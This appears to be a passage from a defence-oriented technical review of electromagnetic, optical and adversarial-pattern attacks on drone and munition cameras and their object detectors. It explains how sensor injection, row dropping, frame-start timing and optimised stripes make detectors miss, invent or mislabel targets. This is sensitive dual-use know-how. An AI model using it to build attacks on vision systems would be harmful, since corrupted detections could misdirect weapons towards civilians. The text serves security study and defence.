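Interference can enter the picture on the analogue path or on the digital link. The analogue path runs from the light-sensitive cells to the converter that turns their voltages into numbers. Any voltage added there changes the brightness of a pixel, and the converter can't separate it from the voltage produced by light. The digital link carries the finished numbers to the image signal processor. The receiver can often detect errors there by comparing each row with the check data the sensor sends alongside it.

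The analogue path is more exposed in some types of sensor than in others. A charge-coupled device (CCD) moves the charge from cell to cell until it reaches a single measuring circuit at the edge of the chip. A complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor (CMOS) sensor measures and amplifies the charge at each cell.

Nearly all consumer cameras now use CMOS sensors, which are cheaper and draw less power than CCDs. CCDs are still used in microscopes, telescopes, some factory and surveillance cameras, and some military systems. All the cells in a CCD capture light at the same moment, so fast-moving objects keep their shape, whereas most cheap CMOS sensors expose one row after another. Both types send out their pixels in sequence.

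*Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (Köhler, Baker and Martinovic, 2021) gave three reasons to expect CCDs to be the more vulnerable type. The charge travels a long way before it is measured, so interference has more places to get in. The amplifier comes at the end of that path, so it strengthens the interference along with the picture. All pixels pass through one circuit in turn, so a well-timed signal can affect a single pixel.

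### The 2021 test on CCD cameras

Köhler and his co-authors tested two CCD cameras, a professional one of a type used in factories and a cheap board camera of a type found in older surveillance systems. They put each camera in a dark, shielded box close to a small antenna. With the signal off, the picture was black apart from sensor noise, so almost anything else that appeared when the signal was on had to come from the interference.

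They described the brightness Y of a pixel with a simpler version of the injection model:

Y = α(C_l + C_m)

C_l is the charge produced by light, C_m is the charge added by the interference, and α is the amplifier's gain. The gain multiplies both charges, and a camera raises it automatically in poor light. A dimmer scene does not always strengthen the effect, however. In the test, the highest gain gave a weaker effect than a slightly lower one, because it also amplified the sensor's own noise until some pixels were already white.

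Köhler and colleagues measured the damage by comparing disturbed frames with undisturbed ones on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. At the most effective frequency, both cameras scored below 0.4. Part of the difference was ordinary noise, because both cameras had turned up their gain in the dark, and even at harmless frequencies they scored below 0.8. One camera responded over a wide range of frequencies and the other only over a narrow one.

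The researchers then varied the signal's strength to follow the brightness of a stored picture, and a logo appeared in the camera's output, clear enough for Google's image-recognition service to read its text. But they assumed that the attacker could not see the camera's output and so could not synchronise the signal with it. The logo appeared at a random position, sometimes split between two frames, and its colours changed depending on which cells the signal hit.

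In a more practical test, the researchers sent random noise at a camera that was reading barcodes. Without interference, the software read the codes in more than 99 percent of frames at the better-lit settings. With interference, the rate fell to 1 percent at the setting that suited the attack best, although the noise was barely visible to a person. The test shows that small changes to an image can make software fail, but it doesn't show whether they would make software report something that isn't there.

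The same procedure had no confirmed effect on either of two CMOS cameras (a webcam and a dome-shaped surveillance camera). The webcam's similarity score dropped at a few frequencies, but manual tests at those frequencies showed no effect. The researchers attributed the drops to a communication problem between the camera and the computer. They concluded that the weakness came from the CCD design, but said other kinds of interference might affect CMOS sensors.

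### GlitchHiker and the missing rows

Two years later, a different team showed that the picture from a CMOS camera can go wrong after it has left the sensor. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *GlitchHiker*, started from a fault that owners of phones, webcams and hobby computers had been reporting for years, in which purple stripes appeared across the picture for no obvious reason. (Qinhong Jiang was the first author of both this study and the later review.)

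To find the cause of the stripes, the researchers held a source of interference over three parts of the camera in turn, shielding the other two each time. The stripes appeared only when the source was over the cable between the sensor and the processor. This cable is meant to resist interference by sending each bit as the difference between the voltages on two wires, so that a disturbance that raises both equally cancels out. Measurements showed that the two wires had picked up unequal amounts of interference, and the difference was enough to corrupt the data.

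The result depended on the receiving computer, a small hobby board called a Raspberry Pi. When a row failed its check, the computer discarded it and wrote the next good row in its place, so all later rows moved up by one. In one example, a raw frame that should have been 384,000 bytes was 3,072 bytes short.

A missing row changes the colours below it because of the filters on the sensor. In a common layout, one row alternates blue and green cells, and the next alternates green and red. The processor assigns colours by position and doesn't account for the missing row. The table shows what happens to a frame that loses its second and fifth rows.

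| Place in the picture | Colours the processor expects | Row that arrives there | Colours in that row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue, green | 1 | Blue, green |
| 2 | Green, red | 3 | Blue, green |
| 3 | Blue, green | 4 | Green, red |
| 4 | Green, red | 6 | Green, red |
| 5 | Blue, green | 7 | Blue, green |

In places 2 and 3, the processor treats green readings as red or blue, and red and blue readings as green. Suppose a patch of grass has a red value of 40, a green value of 120 and a blue value of 40. After the swap, the values are 120, 40 and 120, which is purple. A grey road stays grey because its three values are equal. From place 4 on, the second missing row restores the correct order, so the picture has a coloured band with normal colours above and below it.

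If an even number of neighbouring rows goes missing, the colours stay correct, but the picture shifts upwards and the gap at the bottom keeps its content from an earlier frame. If the end-of-frame marker is also lost, rows from the next frame can fill the gap instead. Losing many rows therefore joins parts of two frames into one picture.

At first the bands appeared at random. To control them, the researchers used the data cable's weak magnetic field to detect when a frame began, then timed their interference to hit the following frames. They could then choose the position, width and number of the bands, but not their content. Each band still shows the same scene with its colours swapped.

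The tests covered eight camera systems, all with CMOS sensors: three hobby boards, two dashboard cameras, a home security camera, an access-control terminal and a smartphone. All eight produced both coloured bands and joined frames, including the five in sealed cases. The interference source was at most 30 centimetres away.

The bands made object detectors miss, invent and mislabel objects, but in most of the tests the researchers didn't choose which error occurred. An attack that controls the picture can therefore disrupt the detector without controlling what it reports. A defender who wants the detector to report a false vehicle in a particular field needs to do more than choose where the purple band appears.

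How far this applies to munitions depends partly on how their software handles bad rows. Jiang and colleagues confirmed that handling in detail only for the Raspberry Pi, with help from its engineers. Another computer might drop the whole frame or repeat the last good row, and neither would produce a coloured band. The Jetson modules found in Russian drones were not among the eight systems.

### GhostShot's false pictures

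In 2025, Ren, Jiang and colleagues, including several members of the GlitchHiker team, returned to CCD cameras and the analogue path. In *GhostShot*, they tried to insert any picture they liked, in grey or colour, under normal lighting. They tested 15 commercial cameras, nine analogue surveillance cameras and six with digital outputs, and all were vulnerable.

A steady signal produces stripes in the camera's picture because it rises and falls faster than the converter can follow. Each sample catches a later cycle of the signal at a slightly different point, so together the samples trace a slow wave that was never in the signal. This effect, called aliasing, also makes spoked wheels seem to turn slowly backwards in films of moving cars.

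This slow wave appears in the picture as stripes, bright at the crests and dark at the troughs. The stripes are horizontal if one wave spreads over many rows, and vertical or slanted if several waves fit into a single row. The researchers could remove the stripes by matching the signal to the camera's sampling, which left an even change in brightness. They then varied the brightness from place to place to draw a shape.

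Köhler and colleagues had stated that C_m could not be negative, so interference could only brighten a pixel. Ren and colleagues corrected this, pointing out that a sample taken in a trough subtracts from the true voltage. They demonstrated it by writing dark letters on a bright background, with an average brightness of 120 for the letters and 181 for the background. The ability to darken pixels matters in daylight, when much of a scene may already be close to white.

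Filters make neighbouring cells in a row measure different colours, so a signal that raises every second sample and lowers the others tints the picture. The researchers could produce any hue this way, but they couldn't control how pale or strong it was. They also couldn't combine a colour picture with a grey one, because the two needed different signals.

The analogue cameras were easier to affect. The interference could brighten their pictures by 114 to 156 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, compared with 41 to 103 for the digital cameras. As the injection model predicts, it could only brighten a black background and only darken a nearly white one.

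The pictures were good enough that phone-style code scanners read false QR codes and object detectors reported false cars and people in dark scenes. Most of these demonstrations used a transmitter a few centimetres from a stationary camera. The researchers measured each camera's response beforehand and adjusted the false picture's colours to allow for the camera's processing. They used the GlitchHiker method of listening for the start of each frame to put the picture in a chosen place.

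GhostShot comes closest of these experiments to what a defender would want, because it controls both what the false object looks like and where it appears. But it worked only on CCD cameras. Ren and colleagues reported no similar effect in CMOS cameras and left open whether one was possible.

### Rainbow bands in a CMOS sensor

Later in 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported a partial answer in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*. They connected a common CMOS sensor to a Raspberry Pi and placed an antenna close to the cable between the two. At one setting, semi-transparent red, green and blue bands appeared over the picture. By changing the signal, the researchers could move the bands closer together or further apart.

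The interference seemed to have changed the pixel values themselves. No rows were missing, so this wasn't the GlitchHiker effect, even though GlitchHiker's main test camera used the same model of sensor. The data wasn't damaged in transit, so the usual checks on the link would have detected no errors.

Zhang and colleagues thought it "highly likely" that the signal acted directly on the pixels, but they left the mechanism to future work. The antenna was next to the cable rather than the sensor, which gives some reason for doubt. The cable also supplies the sensor with power, so interference might have travelled along the supply wires and disturbed the reference voltage R(t) or the converters, which would change the readings without affecting the cells. The published results don't show which happened.

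Researchers photographed 93 street scenes displayed on a screen, with and without interference, and the detectors they tested found fewer of the real objects when the bands were present. The study demonstrates control over the spacing of the bands, but not the ability to produce a chosen shape, a chosen position or a particular kind of false object. It covers only one sensor model, and whether CMOS sensors in general behave this way is still unknown.

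A newer study suggests that damage on the link can also be less orderly. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe two main effects in CMOS cameras: the loss of whole rows, with the familiar coloured bands, and wrong values in individual pixels, which look like scattered specks. Interference would be expected to produce specks when it flips bits and the receiver keeps the damaged row instead of discarding it.

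### Which sensors munitions carry

The little available evidence suggests that munitions use CMOS sensors rather than CCDs, so the CCD results are probably less relevant to a defender. The clearest case is the V2U, a Russian drone used to test self-targeting. SMG Conferences' *AI-Enabled Russian Loitering Munition Built on NVIDIA, Sony, Intel Components* reproduces a parts list that includes a 12.3-megapixel Sony IMX477 CMOS sensor. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*, citing Ukrainian military intelligence, also reports a Sony imaging sensor but doesn't give the model.

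The sensor type is harder to determine in other munitions. ZALA, the maker of the Lancet-3, claims to produce the camera itself, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*. A company can build a camera around someone else's sensor, so the sensor type can't be inferred from this claim. Hackaday's *Teardown of a Shahed-136 Gimbaled Camera* (2026) describes a camera recovered from a long-range attack drone in Ukraine that uses a cheap off-the-shelf video chip to process the picture. Chips of that kind usually work with CMOS sensors, which suggests but does not prove that this camera has one.

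A munition with a modern computer and a detector most likely has a CMOS sensor, because most small digital cameras on the market use one. Some munitions may have CCDs instead. Köhler and colleagues noted in 2021 that analogue CCD cameras were still common in cheap drones, and that some military systems used CCDs for their picture quality. A designer who wants sharp pictures from a fast dive might also choose a CCD because it exposes the whole picture at once, though some CMOS sensors now do this too.

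If so, no one has shown that the most precise attack works on it. A defender would have to rely on coloured bands, joined frames, specks and perhaps rainbow patterns. None of these looks like a tank, though any of them might push an object's score over the detector's threshold.

### Attacks on drone cameras

Researchers have also disturbed drone cameras. The table of attacks in Jiang and colleagues' review lists two such studies, by Kim and colleagues (2022) and Jang and colleagues (2023), and classes both as disrupting. Neither attack required precise timing. The interference had to be strong enough to change the readings, but it didn't have to set them to particular values.

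The same table lists both GlitchHiker's attack on vehicle cameras and the 2021 CCD attack as controlling, although the logo in the CCD attack landed at random positions. The label therefore covers quite different degrees of control. GhostShot, which achieved the most control, isn't in the table, though the review cites it elsewhere.

The difference between the car and drone results may be due more to the experiments than to the cameras. Dashboard and drone cameras can contain the same kind of sensor and link, so it may be possible to control a drone's picture even though nobody in the table has done it. But the methods that gave control in the laboratory relied on a still camera and a receiver close enough to detect when its frames began. A munition in flight meets neither condition, and its frames aren't synchronized with those of the munition beside it, so one signal sent at both would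 probably mark their pictures in different places.

The review covers papers up to August 2025, and its table contains no attack on a munition. Published research supports the claim that radio interference can spoil a drone camera's picture, but it doesn't yet include a case in which someone chose what the picture would show.

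## How a corrupted picture becomes a false target

A detector can report a vehicle where a person sees only stripes or specks, because it responds to numerical patterns in the image.

Researchers study this in three ways. They edit the pixels of stored images in digital tests, use software to imitate interference with a camera in simulated tests, and disturb a real camera with a real signal in physical tests. Digital results are the weakest evidence for a defender because a defender can't set individual pixels in a munition's camera.

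### Why stripes can score as an object

The first layers of a typical detector contain small filters that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an edge or a change of colour. Later layers combine those responses into larger features, such as a row of wheels under a straight edge. Training sets how much each feature counts towards each class. Detectors usually learn from undisturbed pictures, so they don't learn to treat a purple band as a camera fault rather than part of the scene.

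For each box, the network adds up the evidence for a class into a single number, z. Many designs then turn z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports an object when z is above 0. The table applies this rule to the invented truck and shed from the first section and to a patch of bare field.

| What is in the box | "Truck" score | z | Change in z that reverses the result |
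|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.83 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| Shed | 0.31 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Bare field | 0.001 | −6.9 | +6.9 |

The picture of the shed needs a much smaller change than the picture of the field before the detector reports a target. Uncontrolled interference is therefore most likely to create a false target where something already looks a little like a real one. Sheds, parked cars and farm machinery are common in villages and rare in open country, so false targets may tend to appear near people.

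Random corruption can also hide the truck, and there is a reason to expect this more often than a false target. The truck scores well because many features fit together, and a stripe across it can break its outline or change its colours. To create a false truck, a stripe across a field would have to produce a whole set of matching features by accident. But a picture contains thousands of candidate boxes over the background and only a few real objects, so there are many more places where a false target could appear. Only experiments can show which error is more common.

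An inserted picture of a vehicle works more simply, because the filters respond to a false shape with a car's edges and proportions as they would to a real car.

### Created, hidden and relabelled objects

An altered image can make the detector report an object that isn't there, miss a real one, or give a real one the wrong class. The wrong class can be the most dangerous error for civilians. If the detector labels a civilian lorry as an armoured vehicle, the munition could target it with the driver inside.

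Many studies merge these errors into one attack success rate, usually the share of images with at least one error. A rate of 90% could mean a false target in nine images out of ten, or no false targets at all.

The physical GlitchHiker tests counted hidden, created and relabelled objects separately. Coloured bands caused some error in about 83% to 98% of images, depending on the detector. Averaged over four detectors, the bands hid at least one object in 77% of images, created at least one in 60% and relabelled at least one in 28%. An image could count in more than one category. Face detectors were much less likely to detect something that wasn't there. The bands hid a face in 63% of images and created one in 15%.

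The 60% figure is encouraging for a defender, but it covers every class the detectors could recognise. In one example the false object was a train, which a munition searching for armoured vehicles would ignore.

GhostShot, the attack that inserts chosen pictures into CCD cameras, created false objects at the highest rates. In physical tests against 60 dark backgrounds, with the threshold at 0.5, three detectors detected the inserted cars in 97% to 100% of cases and the inserted people in every case. A good enough false picture will therefore produce a false detection, but this doesn't help a defender who can't insert that picture into a CMOS camera.

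The rainbow bands that Zhang and colleagues produced in a CMOS sensor may even reduce the number of false targets, the opposite of what the defender wants. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) point out in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* that precision rose for some detectors under this interference. Precision can rise simply because a detector reports fewer targets. If interference cuts its reports from 80 real trucks and 20 false ones to 50 real and 5 false, precision rises from 0.8 to 0.91, although the detector has become much worse at finding trucks.

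### The 2024 street test

The most useful counts from physical tests come from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*. They put a camera on a bridge over a road and took 94 pairs of photographs, each pair with and without interference. The interference source was right beside the camera's data cable and produced coloured bands like those from GlitchHiker. The team also used 85 pairs from the GlitchHiker researchers, who had photographed street scenes on a screen.

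The tests used three detectors with different designs. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. YOLOv8 finds and classifies objects in a single pass, which makes it fast. Co-DETR uses a transformer, a network that compares all parts of the picture with one another. Each detector ran once with its general training and once after fine-tuning, which is further training on pictures like those it will process in use.

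The team counted missed and false objects separately for people, cars, trucks and buses, and manually removed the errors that the interference hadn't caused. The table shows the combined totals for the four classes.

| Detector | Pictures | Missed objects: general training → fine-tuned | False objects: general training → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Street | 123 → 35 | 29 → 3 |
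| Faster R-CNN | Screen | 23 → 39 | 63 → 6 |
| YOLOv8 | Street | 149 → 92 | 26 → 38 |
| YOLOv8 | Screen | 74 → 94 | 24 → 1 |
| Co-DETR | Street | 76 → 8 | 10 → 1 |
| Co-DETR | Screen | 50 → 6 | 20 → 0 |

The detectors missed a total of 769 objects and reported 221 that weren't there. Misses were more common than false detections in every case except Faster R-CNN with general training on the screen pictures. Random bands therefore seem more likely to hide real vehicles than to produce false ones, at least when real vehicles are in view. Over an empty field there is nothing to hide, so the ratio would be different, but the number of false objects might not be higher.

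Fine-tuning cut the number of false objects from 172 to 49, so the high rate in the GlitchHiker tests may be largely due to detectors that didn't suit the scenes. This matters because an army would presumably train its detector on aerial pictures of military vehicles. But the researchers fine-tuned on the undisturbed photographs from the same two sets, so the detectors had already been trained on nearly the same scenes, an advantage that a munition over new ground wouldn't have.

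The exception is YOLOv8 on the street pictures. After fine-tuning, it reported 34 false trucks in 94 photographs. A map of the image areas that influenced its decision showed that it had mistaken large disturbed areas for parts of a truck. Some of the 34 may be real vehicles given the wrong label, because a class-by-class count treats a bus labelled as a truck as both a missed bus and a false truck. Even so, this is the best evidence that simple bands can make a CMOS camera's detector report something a munition might attack. A fast single-pass detector like YOLOv8 also suits the small computer in a drone.

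The same YOLOv8 model detected only one false object in the 85 screen pictures, and no false trucks. This result can't be used to predict what another detector would do, because it depends too much on the scene and the training pictures.

Small objects were easier to hide. Zhang and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN had particular trouble detecting people and cars seen from above, because the bands stopped it from proposing regions around them. Vehicles a kilometre away also take up only a few pixels in a munition's camera image, so interference at that distance may hide real targets more often than it creates false ones.

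### Simulated stripes

*A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes software that imitates the bands, because physical tests are slow. The software deletes chosen rows from a raw image, closes the gaps, fills the space at the bottom and applies the usual colour processing, which produces the same colour swap as real interference.

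To check the method, the researchers photographed 100 pictures on a screen with and without interference, using four models of CMOS sensor. They worked out which rows each disturbed image had lost and deleted the same rows from the undisturbed image of the same picture. The simulated images were statistically indistinguishable from the disturbed ones as raw data, as finished pictures and in their effect on detection software.

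That last comparison used mean average precision, a standard score that combines false, missed and badly placed detections over a range of thresholds. The result supports the simulation, but it doesn't separate created objects from hidden ones. The software also reproduces only lost rows, not rainbow bands or damaged pixels, and it would mislead a defender whose target handles bad rows differently.

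The same paper collects success rates from earlier physical studies of object detection, which range from 5% for the fine-tuned Co-DETR in the street test to 99% for Faster R-CNN in the GlitchHiker tests. Any error counted as a success in both cases.

### What face recognition adds

Face recognition software decides whether two pictures show the same person, so it can fail to match someone or match them to somebody else, but it doesn't create objects. The July 2026 study by Fitzsimmons and Czajka is still useful here because it was a physical, black-box test on an unmodified phone with a CMOS camera.

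The researchers showed the camera photographs of 50 people on a laptop screen and recorded eight-second clips with and without interference, from at most a few centimetres away. The interference drew thin vertical lines that moved across the picture. They chose the signal for its visible effect and didn't tune it to any of the seven recognition models they tested.

The same disturbance in the same camera can defeat one network without affecting another. At the strictest setting, the model based on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, went from failing in under 1% of comparisons to failing in all of them. A commercial product's failure rate rose from 0% to 22%, and the rates of three other models rose by about two percentage points. Two models didn't fail at all.

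Both unaffected models used ArcFace, a training method that pushes different people's faces far apart in the network's internal representation. A third ArcFace model, a much smaller network for portable devices, did get slightly worse, and the researchers suspect that its size was the reason. Networks on munitions also have to be small, but one comparison between face models is weak evidence about them.

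For one model, the share of people the software accepted as somebody else rose from 14% at the strictest setting to 96% at the most lenient. Much of that rise probably has nothing to do with interference, because the most lenient setting accepts 5% of comparisons between different people. If each comparison were independent, an undisturbed face would match at least one of the 49 others about 92% of the time at that setting.

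The software failed to match a person across two disturbed frames from the same clip, taken only seconds apart. A tracker that links objects by their appearance could lose a vehicle in the same way, which makes the failed matches more directly relevant to munitions.

### False tracks and broken tracks

A munition that requires a target to persist will ignore a false detection unless its tracker accepts it. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) describes attacks on five trackers of a new type. Older trackers find objects in each frame and then link them across frames. The newer ones carry a set of numbers called a query from frame to frame for each object, and can hold only a limited number of queries.

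The researchers designed two attacks. One floods the tracker with persistent false objects until it has no room for real ones. The other corrupts the tracker's memory of real objects, so that it can't recognise them in the next frame. They tested flooding only digitally, but tested memory corruption both digitally and with two kinds of simulated disturbance, one of which imitated the coloured bands from electromagnetic interference.

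In street videos crowded with pedestrians, the digital flooding attack cut a tracker called MOTRv2 from 60 to 30 out of 100 on a combined score for detection and tracking. The attack was meant to displace real tracks, and the false ones didn't necessarily last. In one published example, the tracker dropped every track, real and false, after the researchers altered a single frame. It began to build new ones 15 frames later, which is half a second at 30 frames per second. A munition in that state would have no target, at least briefly.

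Daedalus, an earlier digital attack that fills a detector's output with false boxes, gave mixed results. In crowded scenes it cut one tracker's score from 70 to 63 and another's from 64 to 33. Bouzidi and colleagues concluded that advanced trackers can filter out false objects that don't persist. That seems right for the first tracker, but it can't be true of all advanced trackers.

The simulated interference had a smaller effect. In the less crowded videos, the combined score fell by about 6 points for three trackers, 9 for a fourth and 16 for the fifth. The interference seems mostly to have made the trackers lose people. For every tracker except the worst affected, the share of real people tracked under the right identity fell by 6 to 10 points, while the share of reported people with the right identity fell by less than one point. That second share should have fallen sharply if the interference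 had filled the scene with false people.

These results also depended on knowing the tracker's internal calculations and the true positions of the people. The attack took about three seconds per frame on a powerful desktop graphics card, while a camera running at 30 frames per second would deliver about 90 new frames in that time, so a defender would need a pattern worked out in advance.

### Optimised patterns

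An optimised pattern is a disturbance that a computer has adjusted to cause a particular error. Let x be the picture, θ the adjustable features of the disturbance, such as the position and width of its stripes, and s the detector's score for the false target. The computer looks for

the θ that maximises s(x, θ)

An attacker with white-box access can calculate how a small change in each feature would affect the score, change all the features in the direction that helps the attack, and repeat. An attacker with only black-box access has to try many patterns and compare the results. This requires some output from the system under attack after each attempt, which a munition in flight doesn't provide.

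In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) used flickering light to put stripes into a camera's picture, with an optimiser choosing the stripes to make a classifier report a particular label. They got the chosen label in up to 84% of attempts in simulated and physical tests. They measured relabelling because a classifier gives one label to the whole picture and draws no boxes.

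*CamPI* (2026) produced similar stripes by disturbing a camera's power supply. It optimised the stripes with white-box and black-box methods, simulated the attack on seven classifiers and also tested it physically. It counted a change to any wrong label as a success, so this too was relabelling.

To make a detector report an object that isn't there, researchers have usually put a recognisable picture into the camera. In a physical test for *GhostImage* (2020), researchers used a projector to make a stop sign appear in a lens reflection, and the detector YOLOv3 identified it as one. They assumed that the attacker knew the recognition software, and this knowledge helped especially when the projected image had few pixels.

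GlitchHiker applied optimisation to radio interference by simulating bands on recorded pictures of an object, searching for the arrangement that caused a chosen error, and then producing those bands physically. In its examples, the detector Faster R-CNN missed a truck, reported a person who wasn't there and took a traffic light for a stop sign. Under ideal conditions, then, bands in a CMOS camera's picture can make a detector report a chosen object. But the camera kept adjusting its exposure and sensitivity, so the real bands sometimes differed in colour from the simulated ones, which could change what the detector reported.

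Liu and colleagues reported the most striking success rate for electromagnetic injection in 2025, for an attack called MagShadow. According to Fitzsimmons and Czajka, it reached "up to 99%" success on two detectors and two classifiers with five CCD cameras. The tests covered attacks that aimed at a chosen result and attacks that accepted any error. The 99% is a best case, and their summary doesn't link it to a model or an outcome, so it could refer to a classifier that changed its label. The summary may also be imprecise, since it gives the same "up to 99%" for the light attack by Sayles and colleagues, whose abstract reports up to 84%.

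The table sorts the results by the kind of test and the errors they cover.

| Study or attack | Kind of test | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchHiker | Physical | Created, hidden and relabelled objects, separately |
| GhostShot, false cars and people | Physical, CCD only | Created objects |
| Rainbow bands, Zhang and colleagues | Physical | Overall detection performance |
| Street test, Zhang and colleagues | Physical | False and missed objects, separately |
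| Row deletion, Zhang and colleagues | Simulated, with physical checks | Overall detection performance |
| Fitzsimmons and Czajka | Physical | Failed and mistaken face matches |
| Bouzidi and colleagues, flooding | Digital | Overall tracking performance |
| Bouzidi and colleagues, coloured bands | Simulated | Overall tracking performance |
| Sayles and colleagues | Simulated and physical | Relabelled pictures |
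| *CamPI* | Simulated and physical | Relabelled pictures |
| *GhostImage*, stop sign | Physical | Created object |
| MagShadow | Physical, CCD only | Success rate, with no breakdown in the summary |

### One pattern for many images

A pattern optimised for one picture may fail on the next frame. A universal pattern avoids this by working on many pictures. The computer maximises the average score over a large collection:

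[s(x₁, θ) + s(x₂, θ) + … + s(x_k, θ)] / k

Here x₁ to x_k are k different pictures, and θ is the same for all of them. A defender could use aerial photographs of the area it wants to protect and leave the computer running for days. Nobody would need to see the munition's video during the attack.

A marked sticker on a camera lens works similarly, because it adds the same marks to every picture the camera takes. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) includes such stickers among attacks that don't alter the object itself. Unlike a sticker, which stays in place, unsynchronised interference can appear anywhere in the frame. The average would have to include every possible vertical position, as well as different light levels and signal strengths.

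Each added condition makes the task harder. A pattern made for one picture can use a shed that already nearly scores as a truck. A universal pattern also has to work where there is no such shed, so it must supply most of the evidence itself, as it would in the bare field, where z is −6.9. Coloured bands can add little evidence because they only swap colours already in the picture.

A pattern that works anywhere in the image may create a false target that changes position from frame to frame, and a tracker would probably reject such a target.

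### What a captured munition supplies

A captured munition removes much of the guesswork about hardware and, with luck, about software.

| What the defender needs to know | Whether a captured munition supplies it |
|---|---|
| Sensor, data link and treatment of bad rows | Yes, for that version |
| Object classes, network weights, threshold and tracking rules | Yes, if the software is readable |
| How strongly interference affects the wiring | Partly, because it varies with angle and perhaps between units |
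| Frame rate | Yes, approximately |
| Moment at which another munition's frame begins | No |
| What another munition sees or is already tracking | No |

The weights matter most for optimisation because they let a defender copy the detector and run a white-box search without touching the munition again. The recognition code from the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia shows that access to the weights is plausible, although the press reports mention only the object classes.

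Even with encryption, a defender could still search if the captured munition runs, by showing its camera disturbed pictures and watching whether it tries to steer towards something. Each attempt in this black-box test would give very little information, since a steering command doesn't reveal how close a bounding box came to the threshold.

Even complete software leaves a gap, which the review by Jiang and colleagues expresses as an equation. To control a device, an attacker has to work backwards from the desired result to the false measurements that would produce it:

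[Samp[1], …, Samp[n]] = R(State[n], State[0])

State[n] is the condition the attacker wants the device to reach, State[0] is its condition at the start, and R is the rule that connects them to the required measurements. A captured munition can help a defender work out R, but not State[0] for another munition in the air. If that munition is already following a real truck, a pattern that would have created a convincing target a second earlier may have no effect.

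### Transfer to a retrained detector or another camera

A pattern transfers when it works on a model or camera other than the one it was made for. A defender would depend on transfer because an incoming munition may have newer software than the one the defender studied.

Retraining changes how much each feature counts, so a pattern that exploits small quirks of the old detector may stop working. The street test gives some idea of how large the change can be, although its bands weren't optimised. Fine-tuning cut the false objects across the three detectors from 107 to 7 on the screen pictures, but only from 65 to 42 on the street pictures, where YOLOv8 reported more than before. An army could also retrain on purpose with simulated bands, which Zhang and colleagues found made vision software more robust in a pilot study.

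A pattern that fools a detector through one camera can fail through another, even if the detector stays the same. Phan and colleagues, whose work appears in the *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* survey, designed an attack that fooled a classifier behind one kind of image processing but not behind others. This selectivity was deliberate, so the result shows how much the processing can matter, but not that patterns usually fail to transfer. Electromagnetic interference may also affect each camera differently. Zhang and colleagues, who studied how to detect such attacks, describe the effects as sensitive to the system's configuration and surroundings. Jiang and colleagues found that most injection studies apply to particular devices, which makes the results hard to carry over to others.

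Realistic false pictures should transfer between detectors much better than optimised stripes. GhostShot's inserted cars fooled all three detectors in its test because every car detector has to respond to things that look like cars. Retraining can't easily remove that response without making the detector worse at finding real cars. A defender therefore needs to know little about the network to use a convincing false vehicle, but a lot about it to use stripes. Published methods can produce only stripes on CMOS sensors, which most munitions probably carry, and a software update could make months of work on those stripes useless.

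## Light, sound, printed patterns and decoys

A convincing image of a vehicle would fool most detectors, but radio interference can't yet produce one in a CMOS camera. Light might, because it enters through the lens and every kind of sensor records it. A decoy can too, because the camera films it. Sound disturbs the parts that stabilize the image, and a printed pattern can mislead the tracker. Researchers have tested sound and printed patterns in flight on commercial drones rather than munitions.

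### Pictures inside lens flare

A camera with a projector pointed at it records a bright spot at the projector's position, not the projected picture, because the camera's lens focuses the projector's light into that spot.

*GhostImage* avoids this problem by using lens flare. A little of the light that enters a lens bounces between its glass elements and lands in the wrong part of the picture, where it forms pale polygons called ghosts. They often appear in photographs taken towards the sun. An ordinary lamp makes ghosts of a single colour, but a projector sends different colours in slightly different directions, so its ghosts can contain a coarse picture.

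The position of a ghost depends on where the projector appears in the frame:

G = O − (A − O) / r

G is the position of the ghost, O is the centre of the picture, A is the position of the projector, and r is a constant for each ghost. If r is 2 and the projector is 400 pixels right of centre, the ghost is 200 pixels left of centre. If the munition then turns so that the projector moves 100 pixels left in the picture, everything else on the ground moves left too, but the ghost moves 50 pixels right. A false truck made this way is therefore a poor imitation of a parked truck, because it drifts across the landscape whenever the munition turns.

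Distance also limits the detail of a ghost, because the number of projected points that fit into it drops with the square of the distance to the camera. In the experiments, a ghost held a grid of 32 by 32 points at 1 metre and only 2 by 2 at 5 metres, a steeper drop than the square rule gives. Even by that rule, the same projector would deliver a single point at 32 metres, which could tint part of the picture but couldn't form a shape.

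The researchers measured how often they could create a chosen road sign. In the simpler version, they shrank a picture of the sign to fit the ghost, and a classifier labelled it correctly in 41% of cases at 1 metre, 15% at 4 metres and 10% at 5 metres. The classifier chose among only eight signs, so the result at 5 metres was no better than random guessing, which would be right about 12.5% of the time.

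Patterns optimised for the classifier did much better over the same distances. But when the researchers used a second camera without adjusting their camera model, the success rate fell from 75% at 1 metre to 12.5% at 4 metres, which is again the level of chance. They also cropped each image to the ghost before passing it to the classifier, so no detector had to find it first. The stop sign that YOLOv3 detected by itself is closer to what a defender needs, but it was a single demonstration with no reported success rate.

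Sunlight is another obstacle, because a projector can only add light. The camera's automatic exposure helps by darkening the rest of the picture. Each real object keeps this share of its brightness:

ambient light / (ambient light + projector light)

If the projector adds as much light at the lens as the surroundings do, everything else becomes half as bright and the ghost stands out. On a sunny day that takes an extremely bright projector. In an outdoor test at 4 metres, the researchers changed the label of a real sign in 51% of attempts at dusk, 43% at night and none at noon.

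### Stripes from a flickering light

A flickering light creates stripes in the image from a sensor that exposes its rows one after another, so the attacker doesn't need to project a picture. Rows that are collecting light during a flash come out brighter than the others. Dimmed LED lamps cause the same stripes in indoor videos.

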